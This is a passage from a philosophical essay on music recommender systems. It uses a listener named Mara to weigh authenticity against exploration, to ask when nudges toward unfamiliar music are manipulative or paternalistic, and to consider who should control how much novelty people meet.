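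Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer to anything. Their feeds prompted questions, such as whether to explore their sexuality, and they answered these themselves. Doyle limits his objection to pure deference, where somebody takes the algorithm's output at face value instead of weighing it with other evidence, so it doesn't apply to them. Brown adds that generalizing about oneself can be sensible. A person deciding whether to have a child might reasonably find out how parenthood has gone for people with similar lives and personalities. (Philosophers dispute this example, partly because of L. A. Paul's work on transformative choices.)

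The first reply is convincing, but it depends on people stopping to reflect. Hao had a reason to, because his sexuality matters to him. Mara has little reason to think hard about a playlist name, so she may accept small descriptions of herself without deciding to. Doyle's objection also seems stronger for some states of mind than for others. Mara's enjoyment of the guitar record isn't up to her in the way that her intentions are, and software could reasonably predict it before she knows. But she has to decide for herself whether she should build her evenings around the music, however good the prediction.

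### Experiments in living and self-making

Brown takes a middle position on whether people discover or create themselves. He associates discovery with Rousseau's introspection, and creation with critics of introspection such as Nietzsche. Richard Rorty reads Nietzsche as denying that being authentic means coming to know a truth that was there all along. Brown accepts that people construct many of their desires, but thinks they need self-knowledge to construct ones that will suit them. He says it would be strange to turn oneself into a person suited to pursuits one naturally avoids.

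John Stuart Mill combined the two ideas in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted society to permit different "experiments of living", because people can't tell which ways of life are worthwhile until somebody tries them. He also compared human nature to a tree, which grows according to its inward forces, rather than to a machine built from a model. For Mill, people try unfamiliar ways of living partly to find out what suits them. Exploration therefore serves authenticity, whereas Brusseau sets the two against each other.

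Mill also insisted that people develop judgement only by making choices. Somebody who lets the world choose their plan of life, he wrote, needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. An exploratory recommender therefore fits his ideal only partly, because it introduces people to new things but selects those things for them. When the Asian video platform tested curiosity-based recommendations, the company and the researchers compared the results and learned from them, while the viewers only watched videos. Mara would be running an experiment of her own if she noticed what the record did for her, compared it with pop on similar evenings and decided whether to go on.

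Mill also valued such experiments because other people could learn from them, which requires people to try different things. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) suggests that software may reduce that variety. AI agents chose between pairs of pages on people's behalf, and the first study analysed 42,003 of these choices, about 42 per participant. Generic agents made people's choices less distinct from one another. Personalized agents preserved more of the difference between people but reduced the variety within each person's choices. A recommender only suggests, so its effect is probably weaker. Even so, an exploratory service that played the same Malian record to every pop fan would make them more alike, even though the record was new to each of them.

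Existentialists went further than Mill and denied that people have a nature to be true to. In the lecture published as *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Jean-Paul Sartre argued that people first exist and then define themselves by what they do. He described a student who asked him whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. Sartre thought the student had already partly chosen by deciding whom to ask, since people usually have some idea what an adviser will say. Similarly, if Mara picks a service because it will unsettle her taste, she takes some responsibility for the person it helps her become. Sartre would probably also have held her responsible for letting the record run.

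This supports Brusseau less than it seems to, because Sartre rejected one way of becoming someone new. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he described bad faith, a kind of self-deception. One form is treating oneself as a fixed thing, as Mara would if she took her feed as proof that she could only ever be a pop fan. Sartre thought people can always go beyond their past, but pretending that it has nothing to do with them is another form of bad faith.

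Simone de Beauvoir gave a more direct warning in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947). She described the adventurer, who throws himself into one undertaking after another because he likes the action and cares little what any of them is for. She thought he understood that no values are given to him in advance, but was too indifferent to other people's freedom, on which his own adventures depend. Brusseau's travellers, who value discovery whatever they discover, come close to this figure. Listening to unfamiliar music harms nobody, so in Mara's case the only worry is that she might stop caring what she finds.

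### Who does the creating

If a system supplies the novelty, calling the result self-creation may be misleading. *Existence hacked* (Andreescu, 2025) describes algorithms as partners, co-creators, mentors and figures of authority in people's creative and emotional lives. A mentor and a co-creator contribute to the result to very different degrees.

It is more useful to ask what determines which novelties become part of Mara than to ask who started the change. Parents, teachers and friends start most people's interests, yet we still think people help shape their own characters. Suppose a service offers Mara a thousand unfamiliar items and repeats the ones that hold her attention. Her reactions determine the selection, so the outcome reflects something about her. But they are reactions of the kind in Brown's table. The service keeps whatever caught her eye and drops items that interested her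 little at first but that she would later have been glad to know.

An exploratory recommender trained on engagement can therefore give her a new self made mostly of first-order desires. That self may be completely different from the old one and still be no more her own. Brown's complaint about feeds that confirm people's tastes applies equally to feeds that provoke new ones, which Brusseau's contrast between the two kinds of system leaves out. The spontaneous freedom discussed earlier doesn't require her endorsement, but self-creation does, at least if "self" means that she had a say in what she became.

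The listener plays a larger part in shaping her taste when she does more between recommendations. If she reads about the guitarist, plays the record to a friend who hates it, defends it, and then looks for music the service never offered, the next stage of her taste depends on reasons she has weighed. The company supplied the first record, but it had about as much to do with what followed as a shop that sells someone a first set of paints has to do with the paintings.

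### Whether endless novelty leaves room for commitment

Brown suggests that a person who decided every week who she wanted to become would probably not seem authentic to us, because authenticity also involves committing to particular desires and projects. A service that never stopped providing new interests might make this commitment difficult.

In the earlier example of developing a taste, Mara's enjoyment of Malian guitar was only 1 in the first month but totaled 19 over four months. Suppose that every unfamiliar genre follows the same path. If the service moves her to a new genre each month, every month is a first month, and her total for the year is 12. If she spends four months on each of three genres, her total is 57. Even the pop she has tired of, at 3 a month, would give her 36. So constant novelty could leave her worse off than no novelty at all, and she would never spend long enough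 with any genre to know whether she cared about it.

Enjoyment is only part of what Mara would miss. Frankfurt thought that people make themselves who they are partly by deciding which desires to identify with. Such a decision means little unless it still binds them when another desire is stronger. Bonicalzi and colleagues also note that many philosophers ground personal identity in psychological continuity, or in a coherent story people tell about their lives. If Mara changed so much that she cared about none of the things she used to, it would be hard to call this her freedom, because she wouldn't be there to enjoy it.

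The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that some people live well without experiencing their lives as a narrative, or feeling that the person they were ten years ago was really them. A person also doesn't need commitments in every part of life. Mara can listen to different music every month and remain devoted to her garden and her sister. She may even find the variety easier to enjoy because nothing else depends on it. Endless novelty would be more damaging if one feed supplied her music, politics, friends and ambitions, and replaced them all at the same pace.

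### Whether Mara has to choose

Brusseau's dilemma depends on equating authenticity with the preferences that data reveal, and freedom with leaving those preferences behind. Frankfurt, Christman and Brown give good reasons to reject the first equation. If Mara's authentic self includes what she wants to want, then she can't tell from data about what she plays which service is true to her. If she wishes she were more adventurous, the exploratory service supports her authentic desires, while the confirming one frustrates them by satisfying her habits. The reverse is true if she would rather save her curiosity for the garden.

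The picture of freedom is also too narrow. A person can become someone new by committing more deeply to something she already loves, as a casual pop listener does when she learns to write songs. A recommender wouldn't classify this as unfamiliar, since the music is still pop, but it could change her more than a dozen new genres would.

People who think of the self as a process have less reason to see two kinds of identity here. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) contrasts a stable self, which has fixed interests and persists through time, with a relational self, which is always being formed through its dealings with the world. Brusseau's two options look like the stable self and its absence. A relational self keeps changing, but its past shapes what it can take up next, much as Mara needed some related music before the guitar record could make her curious.

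Some of the conflict remains because the next song must be either familiar or not, so a service has to favour one side each time. A more serious conflict arises when a person firmly rejects a change that her later self would embrace just as firmly, since no account of authenticity makes both selves right. A devout listener might refuse all secular music for reasons she has thought about for years. If a service tried to give her a taste for it, she would have to give up a commitment to accept, and she could reasonably see this as an attack on who she is, even if the service presented it as a chance to become someone new.

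Most of Mara's choices are far from that. She has never decided whether she wants to be a person with broad tastes, and the question may not occur to her until she hears an unfamiliar record. The record will then partly shape her answer, as House's playlists partly shaped House's answer. That needn't make the answer any less Mara's, provided that she gets the chance to give it and that the service would change what it plays if she said no.

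## When a nudge toward the unfamiliar is manipulative or paternalistic

People who call recommenders manipulative often mean that the software influences a listener without her noticing, so she can't refuse the influence the way she can skip a record she dislikes. Others mean that the software appeals to something other than her judgement, whether or not she notices. A service could do one without the other. Paternalism is a separate complaint, that somebody else has decided what is good for her.

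### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting them. The vulnerability may be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear.

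By this test, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is open and helps people think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work without diners noticing. Susser and colleagues add that the benefits may still justify it.

Some manipulation is open, though. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which their targets can hardly miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment, and point out that people who know about an influence can take it into account. But a teenager who nags for a phone isn't trying to conceal anything, and a parent who recognizes the tactic may still give in.

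The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at how the influence affects a person's thinking. In a 1996 paper he described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. This includes the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement, so the account now covers the worn-down parent.

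Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch set a stricter standard in a 2010 essay, quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018). They take autonomy to be control over one's own evaluations and deliberation, and think any push other than rational persuasion reduces it. An employer who starts a voluntary pension plan gives employees a new option, but one who sets a default because employees tend not to change it is pushing them, even if they end up better off.

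Almost everything short of argument fails this strict standard, including behavior that hardly anybody would call manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a date, for example, is trying to make an impression, though one evening's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is like. Hausman and Welch concede that even an honest persuader may succeed through a soft smile, but they reply that the persuader still has a different aim from someone who sets out to exploit inattention.

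With a recommender, it is hard to say whose aim matters. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers the company, its employees and the software. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, perhaps no employee foresaw the outcome, and attributing intentions to software is even more controversial. He therefore compares the company to a landlord whose neglected building collapses on the tenants, where nobody needs to ask what the landlord intended. On his view, an online influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained from it, unless something outweighs the wrong.

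For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for considerations that really count in favour of what they do, and that their decisions fit reasonably well with their commitments and projects. In his example, Alice means to spend her free evenings learning French. A fictional social network shows her photographs of her friends at parties, then an advertisement for concert tickets, because its software has learned that this sequence gets clicks from people like her. She buys two tickets. One concert doesn't stop her from learning French, but if the same thing happens most evenings, she never learns it.

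He leaves open whether to call this manipulation, so his account competes with the others as much as it adds to them. There is some support for separating manipulation from loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, which criticises Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether a technology reduces people's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry goes further and gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into a class that makes her more reflective and opens up careers. So even if the service manipulated Mara, she may be no less autonomous for it.

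*Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) suggests testing how recommenders affect autonomy by adapting a psychological questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. People rate how far their actions agree with their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others control them. Researchers could compare the average scores of people who use different recommenders. But this method would miss some of what worries Susser and colleagues, because people can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

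### Nudges that adapt

In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) contrasts speed bumps with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces drivers to do anything, but the navigation responds to each driver. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, it calculates a new route from the car's new position and live traffic data. A speed bump treats all drivers alike and stays the same however they respond.

Yeung describes three ways such a system keeps adjusting. It changes what a person sees in response to their behaviour, sends data back to the company, which may reuse it for other purposes, and takes account of trends among all its users. If Mara skips the guitar record, the service can try a gentler track tomorrow, store the skip for another product, and use other pop fans' reactions to choose the gentler track.

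An adaptive system can find people's weaknesses by trial and error, whereas a cafeteria manager has to guess at them. Suppose the service tries guitar tracks at different times of the week. Mara finishes 10% of them on weekday mornings, 30% while she washes up, and 60% late on Sundays, when she is often lonely. (The figures are invented.) A bandit method would soon move most of the guitar music to Sunday night. Nobody at the company would have decided to use her loneliness, and the software would have no record of it, only of when she is most likely to finish a track.

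This is a problem for any test that requires an intention. Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues that an influence can be manipulation only if it occurs partly because of the effect it tends to have. The Sunday tracks meet this condition, since the software plays them on Sunday because they work then. By contrast, if Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is feeling insecure, he isn't manipulating her, because he would have sent the same message anyway. Graff thinks the proposal is broadly right but hard to apply, because people often can't explain why complex software chose one item over another. That is one reason he prefers to ask about foreseeable risk.

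### Four ways to offer the same record

The service could introduce Mara to the Malian record in several ways. It could show her a headline, "You'll never guess who taught this guitarist", and give the name only after she taps. It could label the record "Outside your usual music. You finished two blues songs last week, and many listeners hear a likeness." It could play the record unlabeled between two pop songs, as it did. Or it could do that late on a Sunday because its data show that she seldom skips anything then.

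| How the record arrives | Is it hidden exploitation? | Does it induce a mistake? | Does it threaten her reasons or projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline without the name | Mostly no, since she can see what is missing | Yes, if the answer is trivial | Yes, if such headlines fill her evenings |
| Labelled and explained | No | No, if the label is honest | Seldom |
| Unmarked | Arguably | No | Hardly |
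| Unmarked, timed for loneliness | Yes | Depends what she does next | Yes, if it becomes a pattern |

The headline exploits readers' wish to close an information gap, but it does so openly, so it mostly passes the hidden-influence test. Noggle's account better explains what can be wrong with it. Readers are usually glad when a detective story withholds a name for 300 pages. But if the guitarist's teacher was an uncle nobody has heard of, and the writer knew this would disappoint Mara, the headline got more of her attention than its answer deserved.

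She may have seen so many of these headlines that she laughs and scrolls on. Bonicalzi and colleagues help explain why the headline can still be objectionable. They distinguish the abilities that make someone autonomous from the right to be treated as an autonomous person. A campaign designed to mislead can violate that right even if experienced users no longer fall for it.

The label does best on every test, although a label can be true and still mislead. Graff mentions Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature. In one published example, the explanation given for a bath bomb advertisement was the person's interest in personal care, with no reason for why it appeared when it did. If Mara's service had just bought a Malian catalogue, a label that mentioned only her blues listening would leave out the purchase, which she might most want to know about. The labels in the Brazilian book experiment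 were worse because they gave people false beliefs by showing made-up numbers of readers.

Even a good reason can be unwelcome. Graff adapts an example of Noggle's in which someone has thought for a long time about charity and decided to support the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this describes starving children so vividly that the person abandons the decision. The children's hunger is a real reason to donate, but the acquaintance has made it harder for the donor to act on a considered commitment. An honest label could likewise make it harder for Mara to keep her resolution if she had resolved to spend her evenings at the piano.

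The tests give the most conflicting results for the unmarked record. Mara can hear the song, so it isn't hidden, but she doesn't know that the service put it there to interest her in something new, or that the plan depended on people's tendency to let things play. She couldn't easily discover this by thinking it over, which makes the record a lot like the food at eye level. Yet she formed no false belief and felt no misplaced emotion, and letting an unknown song run for three minutes isn't a mistake.

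Noggle's account seems more convincing here, because hearing a song is how anyone finds out whether it is good. The unmarked record gave Mara what she needed to judge it, whereas a pension default doesn't help employees judge pensions. The same defence would be weaker for an unmarked political article, since a reader may need to know who selected it and why. A music service could state in its settings that one song in 20 comes from outside the listener's usual tastes, which would make the influence easy to discover without spoiling any particular surprise.

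Susser and colleagues would clearly condemn the record timed to reach a lonely listener, if someone intended the timing. They cite internal Facebook documents, which an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017, about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Graff distinguishes inducing a mood, as the party photographs did in Alice, from exploiting an existing one, and thinks either can be wrong.

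Noggle's account is less decisive, because Mara's loneliness is real and quiet music may be a sensible response to it. A friend who knew that Sundays were hard for her might bring the record round on a Sunday for that reason. But the friend wants her to be less lonely, and would be just as happy to talk. The software has no such aim, and would keep recommending the music on Sunday nights even if it made her feel worse, as long as she let it play. If the record comforts her and she goes to bed, it has done little harm. If the service uses the moment to sell her a year's subscription, she may find on Monday that she has committed to something she wanted only because of her mood the night before.

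The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that prompted the charge. This is useful advice for designers because the features here have different remedies. A better answer would fix the headline, and a notice in the settings would fix the unmarked record. To fix the Sunday record, the company would have to stop the software from learning when she is easiest to influence.

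### Curiosity as a vice and as a virtue

The headline and the label both work by making Mara curious, so her curiosity alone doesn't show that a service respects her. For centuries, many Christian writers treated curiosity as a vice. In the *Confessions*, written around 400, Augustine called it the lust of the eyes and observed that people will run to look at a mangled corpse even though it makes them shudder. He no longer went to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but a chase he passed in the countryside could still distract him from serious thought. He worried mainly that these things drew him away from God, but someone who doesn't share his faith can still recognise the experience of giving something attention without deciding that it deserves any.

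In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes came close to praising curiosity when he called it a "lust of the mind", though the phrase often gets him listed among its critics. He defined curiosity as the desire to know why and how, thought it distinguished humans from other animals, and rated its pleasures above the brief ones of the body. He described happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, with no final point of rest. This is more troubling for a designer of feeds, because a good enough recommender could supply the next object indefinitely.

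In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger criticised curiosity mainly for its restlessness. He described it as seeking out the new only to jump to something newer, and looking at things without staying to understand them, and he contrasted it with wonder. His criticism applies well to a service that moves Mara to another genre every few days, but much less to one that keeps returning to the same guitarist until she can tell his songs apart.

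Modern defenders of curiosity usually mean something more demanding than wanting an answer. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Lani Watson described the inquisitive person as motivated and able to engage sincerely in good questioning. Good questioning takes skill, since a person has to work out what is worth asking, whom to ask, and when. Jason Baehr, in *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), based the intellectual virtues on a love of things like knowledge and understanding, and in later work he added that they require judgement about when and how far to pursue a question. Critics and defenders are largely describing different habits, and a recommender can encourage either.

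When Mara taps the headline, she wants the answer to a question somebody else wrote, and her interest may end once she learns the name. If the label makes her wonder why the record sounds like the blues, she might go on to ask questions the service didn't supply, such as which music influenced the other and who would know. Making someone curious respects them when the answer is worth having, they have room for their own questions, and they can easily drop the matter. A designer can check for this by putting the answer in the headline. If people read that the guitarist learned from his uncle and still want to hear him, they were interested in the music.

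Leaving the choice of questions to software raises a further worry, even when the software chooses well. Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that directing one's attention judiciously is a moral skill, and that current recommenders tend to interfere with it. Platforms may direct people to the right things, but not in the right way, to the right degree or for the right reasons. A person who relied on a feed for every worthwhile question could become worse at finding one alone. This matters more for Mara's ability to notice that a neighbour needs help than for her choice of music.

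### Who says Mara should broaden her taste?

Paternalism means interfering with or steering someone's choices for their own good, without their agreement. A company that plays Mara the guitar record only to keep her subscription isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for her good, although it may still be manipulating her. A public broadcaster that played her the record because it considered narrow tastes bad for people would be paternalistic, even if it were right about narrow tastes.

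In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) points out that correcting a choice requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own "purified" preferences, roughly what she would prefer if she made no errors. Hausman objects that, according to behavioural economics itself, people don't have a stable ranking of the alternatives. Mara's ratings, which changed as she listened, fit that description.

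Mara's case for being left alone is stronger than the usual case against nudges. Many people who save too little for retirement say they want to save more, so a nudge can help them do what they already intend. Mara makes no comparable error by playing pop. She may be missing something, but so is everyone with a favourite kind of music. Anyone who wants to broaden her taste must therefore argue that breadth is good for her, or good in itself, and can't claim to be merely fixing a flaw in her reasoning.

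A gentle influence isn't always more respectful than a forceful one. Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes an effective subliminal message, "Brush your teeth!", during television programmes. They think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who knows the penalty still makes her own decision. Similarly, a service that openly made everyone hear one unfamiliar song an hour would restrict Mara more than an unmarked pick does, but she would know what was happening and could cancel her subscription.

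The philosopher Jeremy Waldron finds "an element of insult" in nudging. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, tries to work out when nudges really are insulting. He notes that nudges succeed or fail across whole populations. An employer that has to enrol new staff in a health insurance plan by default, for example, can't know what each of them would want. Making the moderate plan the default seems reasonable if most staff would choose it on reflection, but promoting it when most would choose the cheap plan looks much more like disrespect.

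Suppose that 700 of a service's 1,000 listeners would welcome one unfamiliar song in 20 if they thought about it, and 300 would not. Including the songs by default then serves more people than leaving them out, as long as the 300 can easily switch them off. Real listeners are harder to divide into two groups. Gingerich observes that many people have no settled view about what they want to want, and that deciding which choices are most important to make for oneself takes a lifetime.

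He ends by rejecting a general objection to nudges, arguing that governments should instead ask whether a particular nudge keeps people from engaging directly with the reasons that bear on a decision they ought to make for themselves. Companies can ask the same question. Few people need to deliberate about what plays while they wash up, but most would want to deliberate about their religion or their vote. So it could be acceptable for a service to slip in an unfamiliar song but not an unfamiliar sermon. In Mara's case, the simplest answer to the charge of paternalism is to ask her whether she wants to hear new music, because if she says yes, the service is doing what she asked.

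### No ordering is neutral

Defenders of nudging reply that somebody will influence Mara whatever happens. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that "No website lacks a design". This point, like Jesse and Jannach's about ordering, is a good reply to anyone who wants a service with no influence.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry imagines Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so packed that he can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just before it closes. Jones could have avoided that bump, so the crowd doesn't excuse it. In the same way, Mara's service has to play some song next, but nothing requires the company to choose one because she is lonely.

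The argument that some design choice is unavoidable also covers less than its defenders sometimes suggest. A list has to have some order, but a company doesn't have to make items play automatically, send a notification at 11 p.m. or leave the key fact out of a headline. It can't defend these choices by saying that it had to do something.

Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. But they ask whether a design distorts decisions more than they would have been distorted anyway, and they hold that calculated shaping imposes one person's will on another even when it adds no distortion. By that standard, an alphabetical list of bands, which gives ABBA an unearned advantage over ZZ Top, is less objectionable than a list calculated to steer listeners that distorts their choices just as much.

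Their second distinction is incomplete, because calculation sometimes helps. A list that starts with what Mara has asked for is more calculated than an alphabetical one, and it serves her better. It matters more whether the company could tell her its reason for the order and expect her to accept it. She would easily accept "You asked for more acoustic music," but not "You skip less when you're unhappy." She might accept "This label pays us more" if the service were free and had said so from the start.

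### Steering and widening

A service can steer Mara toward a particular taste, or it can try to show her more of what exists. Reviglio, in *Towards a taxonomy for designing serendipity in personalized news feeds*, draws a related distinction between convergent systems, which try to find the right thing for a person at the right time, and divergent systems, which increase the diversity of what people meet in order to expand their horizons. He thinks the big services mostly use convergent systems. He also says that every recommendation is a nudge and every nudge embeds values, so showing Mara a wider range isn't neutral either. It assumes that meeting more kinds of music is worth some of her time. But that assumes less than choosing which kind she should come to love, and people with very different tastes could accept it.

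In Yeung's comparison with Google Maps, the software keeps recalculating until the driver reaches the address they entered. In Hou and colleagues' system, the platform chooses the destination. If Mara ignored one step towards it, such software could look for another route. Constant adaptation helps a driver get where they want to go, but it can become a form of pursuit when someone else has chosen the destination.

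Steering someone towards a value is therefore unobjectionable when they chose that value. If Mara asked for help in learning to love classical music, she would want the service to keep recommending it even when she got bored, and one that switched to reggae for the sake of variety would let her down. Widening can be an imposition on a listener who has good reasons for keeping to one tradition.

A service may also steer people while appearing to widen their tastes. As Varshney notes, it may introduce everyone to the same unfamiliar things. Suppose a service recommends unfamiliar music to 1,000 pop fans for a year. If they end up with new favourites in 100 different styles, it has probably widened their tastes. If 800 of them end up favouring music from the same Malian label, which the company owns, they have good reason to be suspicious, even though no single recommendation would have looked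 odd. The label's music might just be very good, and the company could test this by giving other labels the same exposure.

The two practices also differ in how they handle a refusal. A system with a target has a reason to treat Mara's "no" as an obstacle, while one that only widens her choices can accept it and offer something else. But a skip may only mean "not tonight", and unfamiliar music may take several hearings to enjoy. If the service also had a button for "no more of this", it could reasonably try the record again after a skip. Once she pressed the button, it should stop, and it should not use the blues to lead her back to the guitar.

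## Who decides how much novelty a person meets

A service that stops when Mara presses "no more of this" treats her well, but the company could remove the button tomorrow. It could also raise the share of unfamiliar songs from one in 20 to one in three, or cut it to none, without asking her. If freedom means non-domination, the company's power to make these changes makes her less free even if it never uses it.

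### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, objects specifically to arbitrary power. Roughly, power is arbitrary when its holder doesn't have to answer for it to the people it affects. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, imagine a woman who may vote only if her husband permits it. He permits it, so nobody interferes with her, but she would lose her vote if he changed his mind. Pettit therefore requires interference to be "robustly" absent, meaning it would stay absent however friendly or hostile other people became.

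Suppose the founder of Mara's exploratory service loves West African music and wants listeners to discover it. The founder then sells the company, and the new owner fills the unfamiliar slots with music from its own label. On Pettit's view, Mara was already less free before the sale, because only the founder's goodwill prevented such a change. The owner of a confirming service has the same power, so non-domination gives no reason to prefer familiar music.

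Companies change these systems on their own authority. Rubel and colleagues recount that in 2012 YouTube changed its recommender to favour watching time over clicks, partly to discourage misleading headlines. Viewers had no vote on the change, though many may have welcomed it. Watching time then grew by 50% a year until 2015. By the company's own analysis, recommendations drove almost three-quarters of viewing time on the site.

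In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) say a platform has recommendation power when it combines power over information with power as an intermediary that people can't easily bypass. They list 15 objectives, besides giving independent advice, that can guide how a platform designs its recommendations. Mara can't tell from a song which of these objectives led the platform to recommend it.

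The husband can stop his wife from voting, but the service can't stop Mara from skipping a song, searching for another or cancelling, which weakens the comparison. Domination is only part of Rubel and his co-authors' case, however. They think that people whom YouTube's recommendations have radicalized may not be subject to arbitrary power in the traditional sense, but may still be less free because of how their beliefs and values formed. They therefore propose "ecological non-domination", which requires both the absence of unchecked power and good conditions for forming and acting on one's own desires.

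In practice, the details of the design matter. Uber's app lines up a driver's next passenger before the current ride ends, unless the driver changes the setting. Rubel and colleagues don't object to this default, since drivers can see it and may have their own reasons to keep it. They do object to the bonus tiers that led one driver to complete 94 rides in about three days while chasing "platinum" status. A visible default of one unfamiliar song in 20 resembles the passenger queue, while a stream of unpredictable finds that kept Mara up until two in the morning would be closer to the bonus tiers.

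It seems best to treat domination by a recommender as a matter of degree. A music service has little power over Mara if she could replace it in five minutes. It has more if she would lose ten years of playlists by leaving, or if every rival chose music the same way. It may have much more power over a Malian guitarist who depends on it for an audience. The power shrinks when people can see the rule behind the recommendations, when their settings stay as they left them, and when somebody outside the company can enforce both.

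### Making a culture together

Even if Mara could leave without losing anything, her choice would affect other people. Gingerich is concerned with cultural democracy, in which everyone has a fair chance to help shape a society's tastes, values and ways of life. He thinks democracy needs this because elections and laws determine only part of how people live. People also get ideas about what is worth doing from songs, jokes and families. Those who constantly absorb others' influence but can't influence them back aren't on equal terms with them.

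Cultural democracy also depends on individuals meeting varied works often, directly and spontaneously, in a way that could change what they like. Gingerich argues that platforms tend to discourage this because they profit from predictable tastes, and use people's predictability to make them even more predictable.

He accepts that platforms probably help cultural democracy in some ways, and that his argument depends on assumptions about what companies want and how people use their services. He is comparing today's platforms with what they could become under different rules. The Netflix experiment described earlier, in which a better recommender slightly broadened viewing, didn't test that comparison.

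Because of this concern, he doesn't think individual consent is enough. Under European privacy law, Mara can agree to let a service collect her data and personalize her feed. Many people will agree, because the service satisfies their immediate tastes so well. Each of them is then a little less likely to go to an unknown musician's concert or to lend a friend a strange record, and the friend never consented to that loss.

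An exploratory service wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because if one company chose everybody's discoveries, listeners might have broad tastes but almost no part in shaping them.

### Gingerich's four remedies

Gingerich considers four ways to change this and finds problems with all of them. The mildest is the serendipitous nudge, in which a service could add a button that plays something unrelated to a person's past choices (an idea he takes from Sunstein) or a "challenge" button that plays a song the software expects them to dislike. However, a song drawn at random from a huge catalogue gives Mara no reason to care about it, whereas a friend's enthusiasm would. Many people would also never press the button, since the familiar song is always easier to choose.

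He also considers oversight boards, modelled on the one that reviews Facebook's decisions to remove posts. In January 2021 that board overturned the removal of a breast cancer awareness post, but it decides only whether posts stay up, not how often people see them. A board for recommenders could have the authority to order changes to an algorithm, including ones that produce more serendipity. Companies probably wouldn't volunteer for strong oversight, so a law would have to impose it. Even then, a body that works like a court is better at settling individual disputes than at correcting gradual cultural change, and no single listener could show that they were owed a recommendation of unfamiliar music.

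Public options are services that the state pays for, as it has long paid for some broadcasters. They are hard to fund adequately. Quaero, a European attempt to rival Google's search engine, received €198 million in public funds and closed in 2013, while Google's parent company was worth more than $1.2 trillion by January 2021. Gingerich therefore suggests paying critics to recommend music, since they don't need vast records of people's behaviour, and giving them protections like those academics have. He would fund several such services with different standards to avoid creating an official taste. These services might still attract too few people to affect the wider culture.

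The most radical remedy is user control, in which users and workers would hold enough seats on a platform's board to outvote its investors. Because small groups might never win an election, Gingerich would also let subcultures oversee the recommendations that concern them. He imagines a "Collegium of Punks" that reviews some of Spotify's punk recommendations, argues about what punk is, and splits into smaller boards. He wants to allow such splits because they would prevent any one group's idea of punk from becoming compulsory.

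User control responds most directly to Pettit's worry, because it transfers power from the company to users instead of asking the company to use it well. But users could abuse that power too. A council of purists might reject a guitar record that borrowed from pop, even though that record could be the one most likely to interest Mara. Gingerich replies that rules could require such groups to widen people's options, and that the profit motive may be just as likely to lead to abuse.

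In the United States, compulsory versions of these remedies would probably fail in court. The Supreme Court once let the government require broadcasters to cover differing views because radio frequencies were scarce. Streaming services face no such scarcity, and courts have treated the ranking of search results as an editorial decision that the First Amendment protects. Gingerich's case for regulation therefore depends on courts interpreting the First Amendment differently.

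### What a listener can control

Some power can move to Mara without a new board or a new service. The main controls differ in what they let her decide.

| Control | What Mara decides | What she leaves to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity slider | How much of her feed is unfamiliar | Which unfamiliar items she gets |
| Reset | When the service discards her past | What it plays while it learns again |
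| Feed without profiling | That her behaviour won't set the order | The rule that sets it instead |
| Wishes in plain language | Subjects, moods and things to avoid | Whatever she didn't think to mention |
| Agent that works for her | Its aims, and perhaps who runs it | The search and the selection |

TikTok and Instagram have both introduced a way to reset the feed, but a reset may not help for long. In the TikTok test described earlier, an account used to watch videos on only one topic soon received many more on that topic. If Mara reset her feed and then behaved as before, it could soon look much the same.

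A feed without profiling doesn't guarantee novelty either. It might show the newest or most popular items first, and ranking by popularity would probably narrow what people watch, as the Netflix estimates suggested. It limits what a company can do with its knowledge of Mara, which is valuable in itself, but it won't necessarily lead her to Malian guitar.

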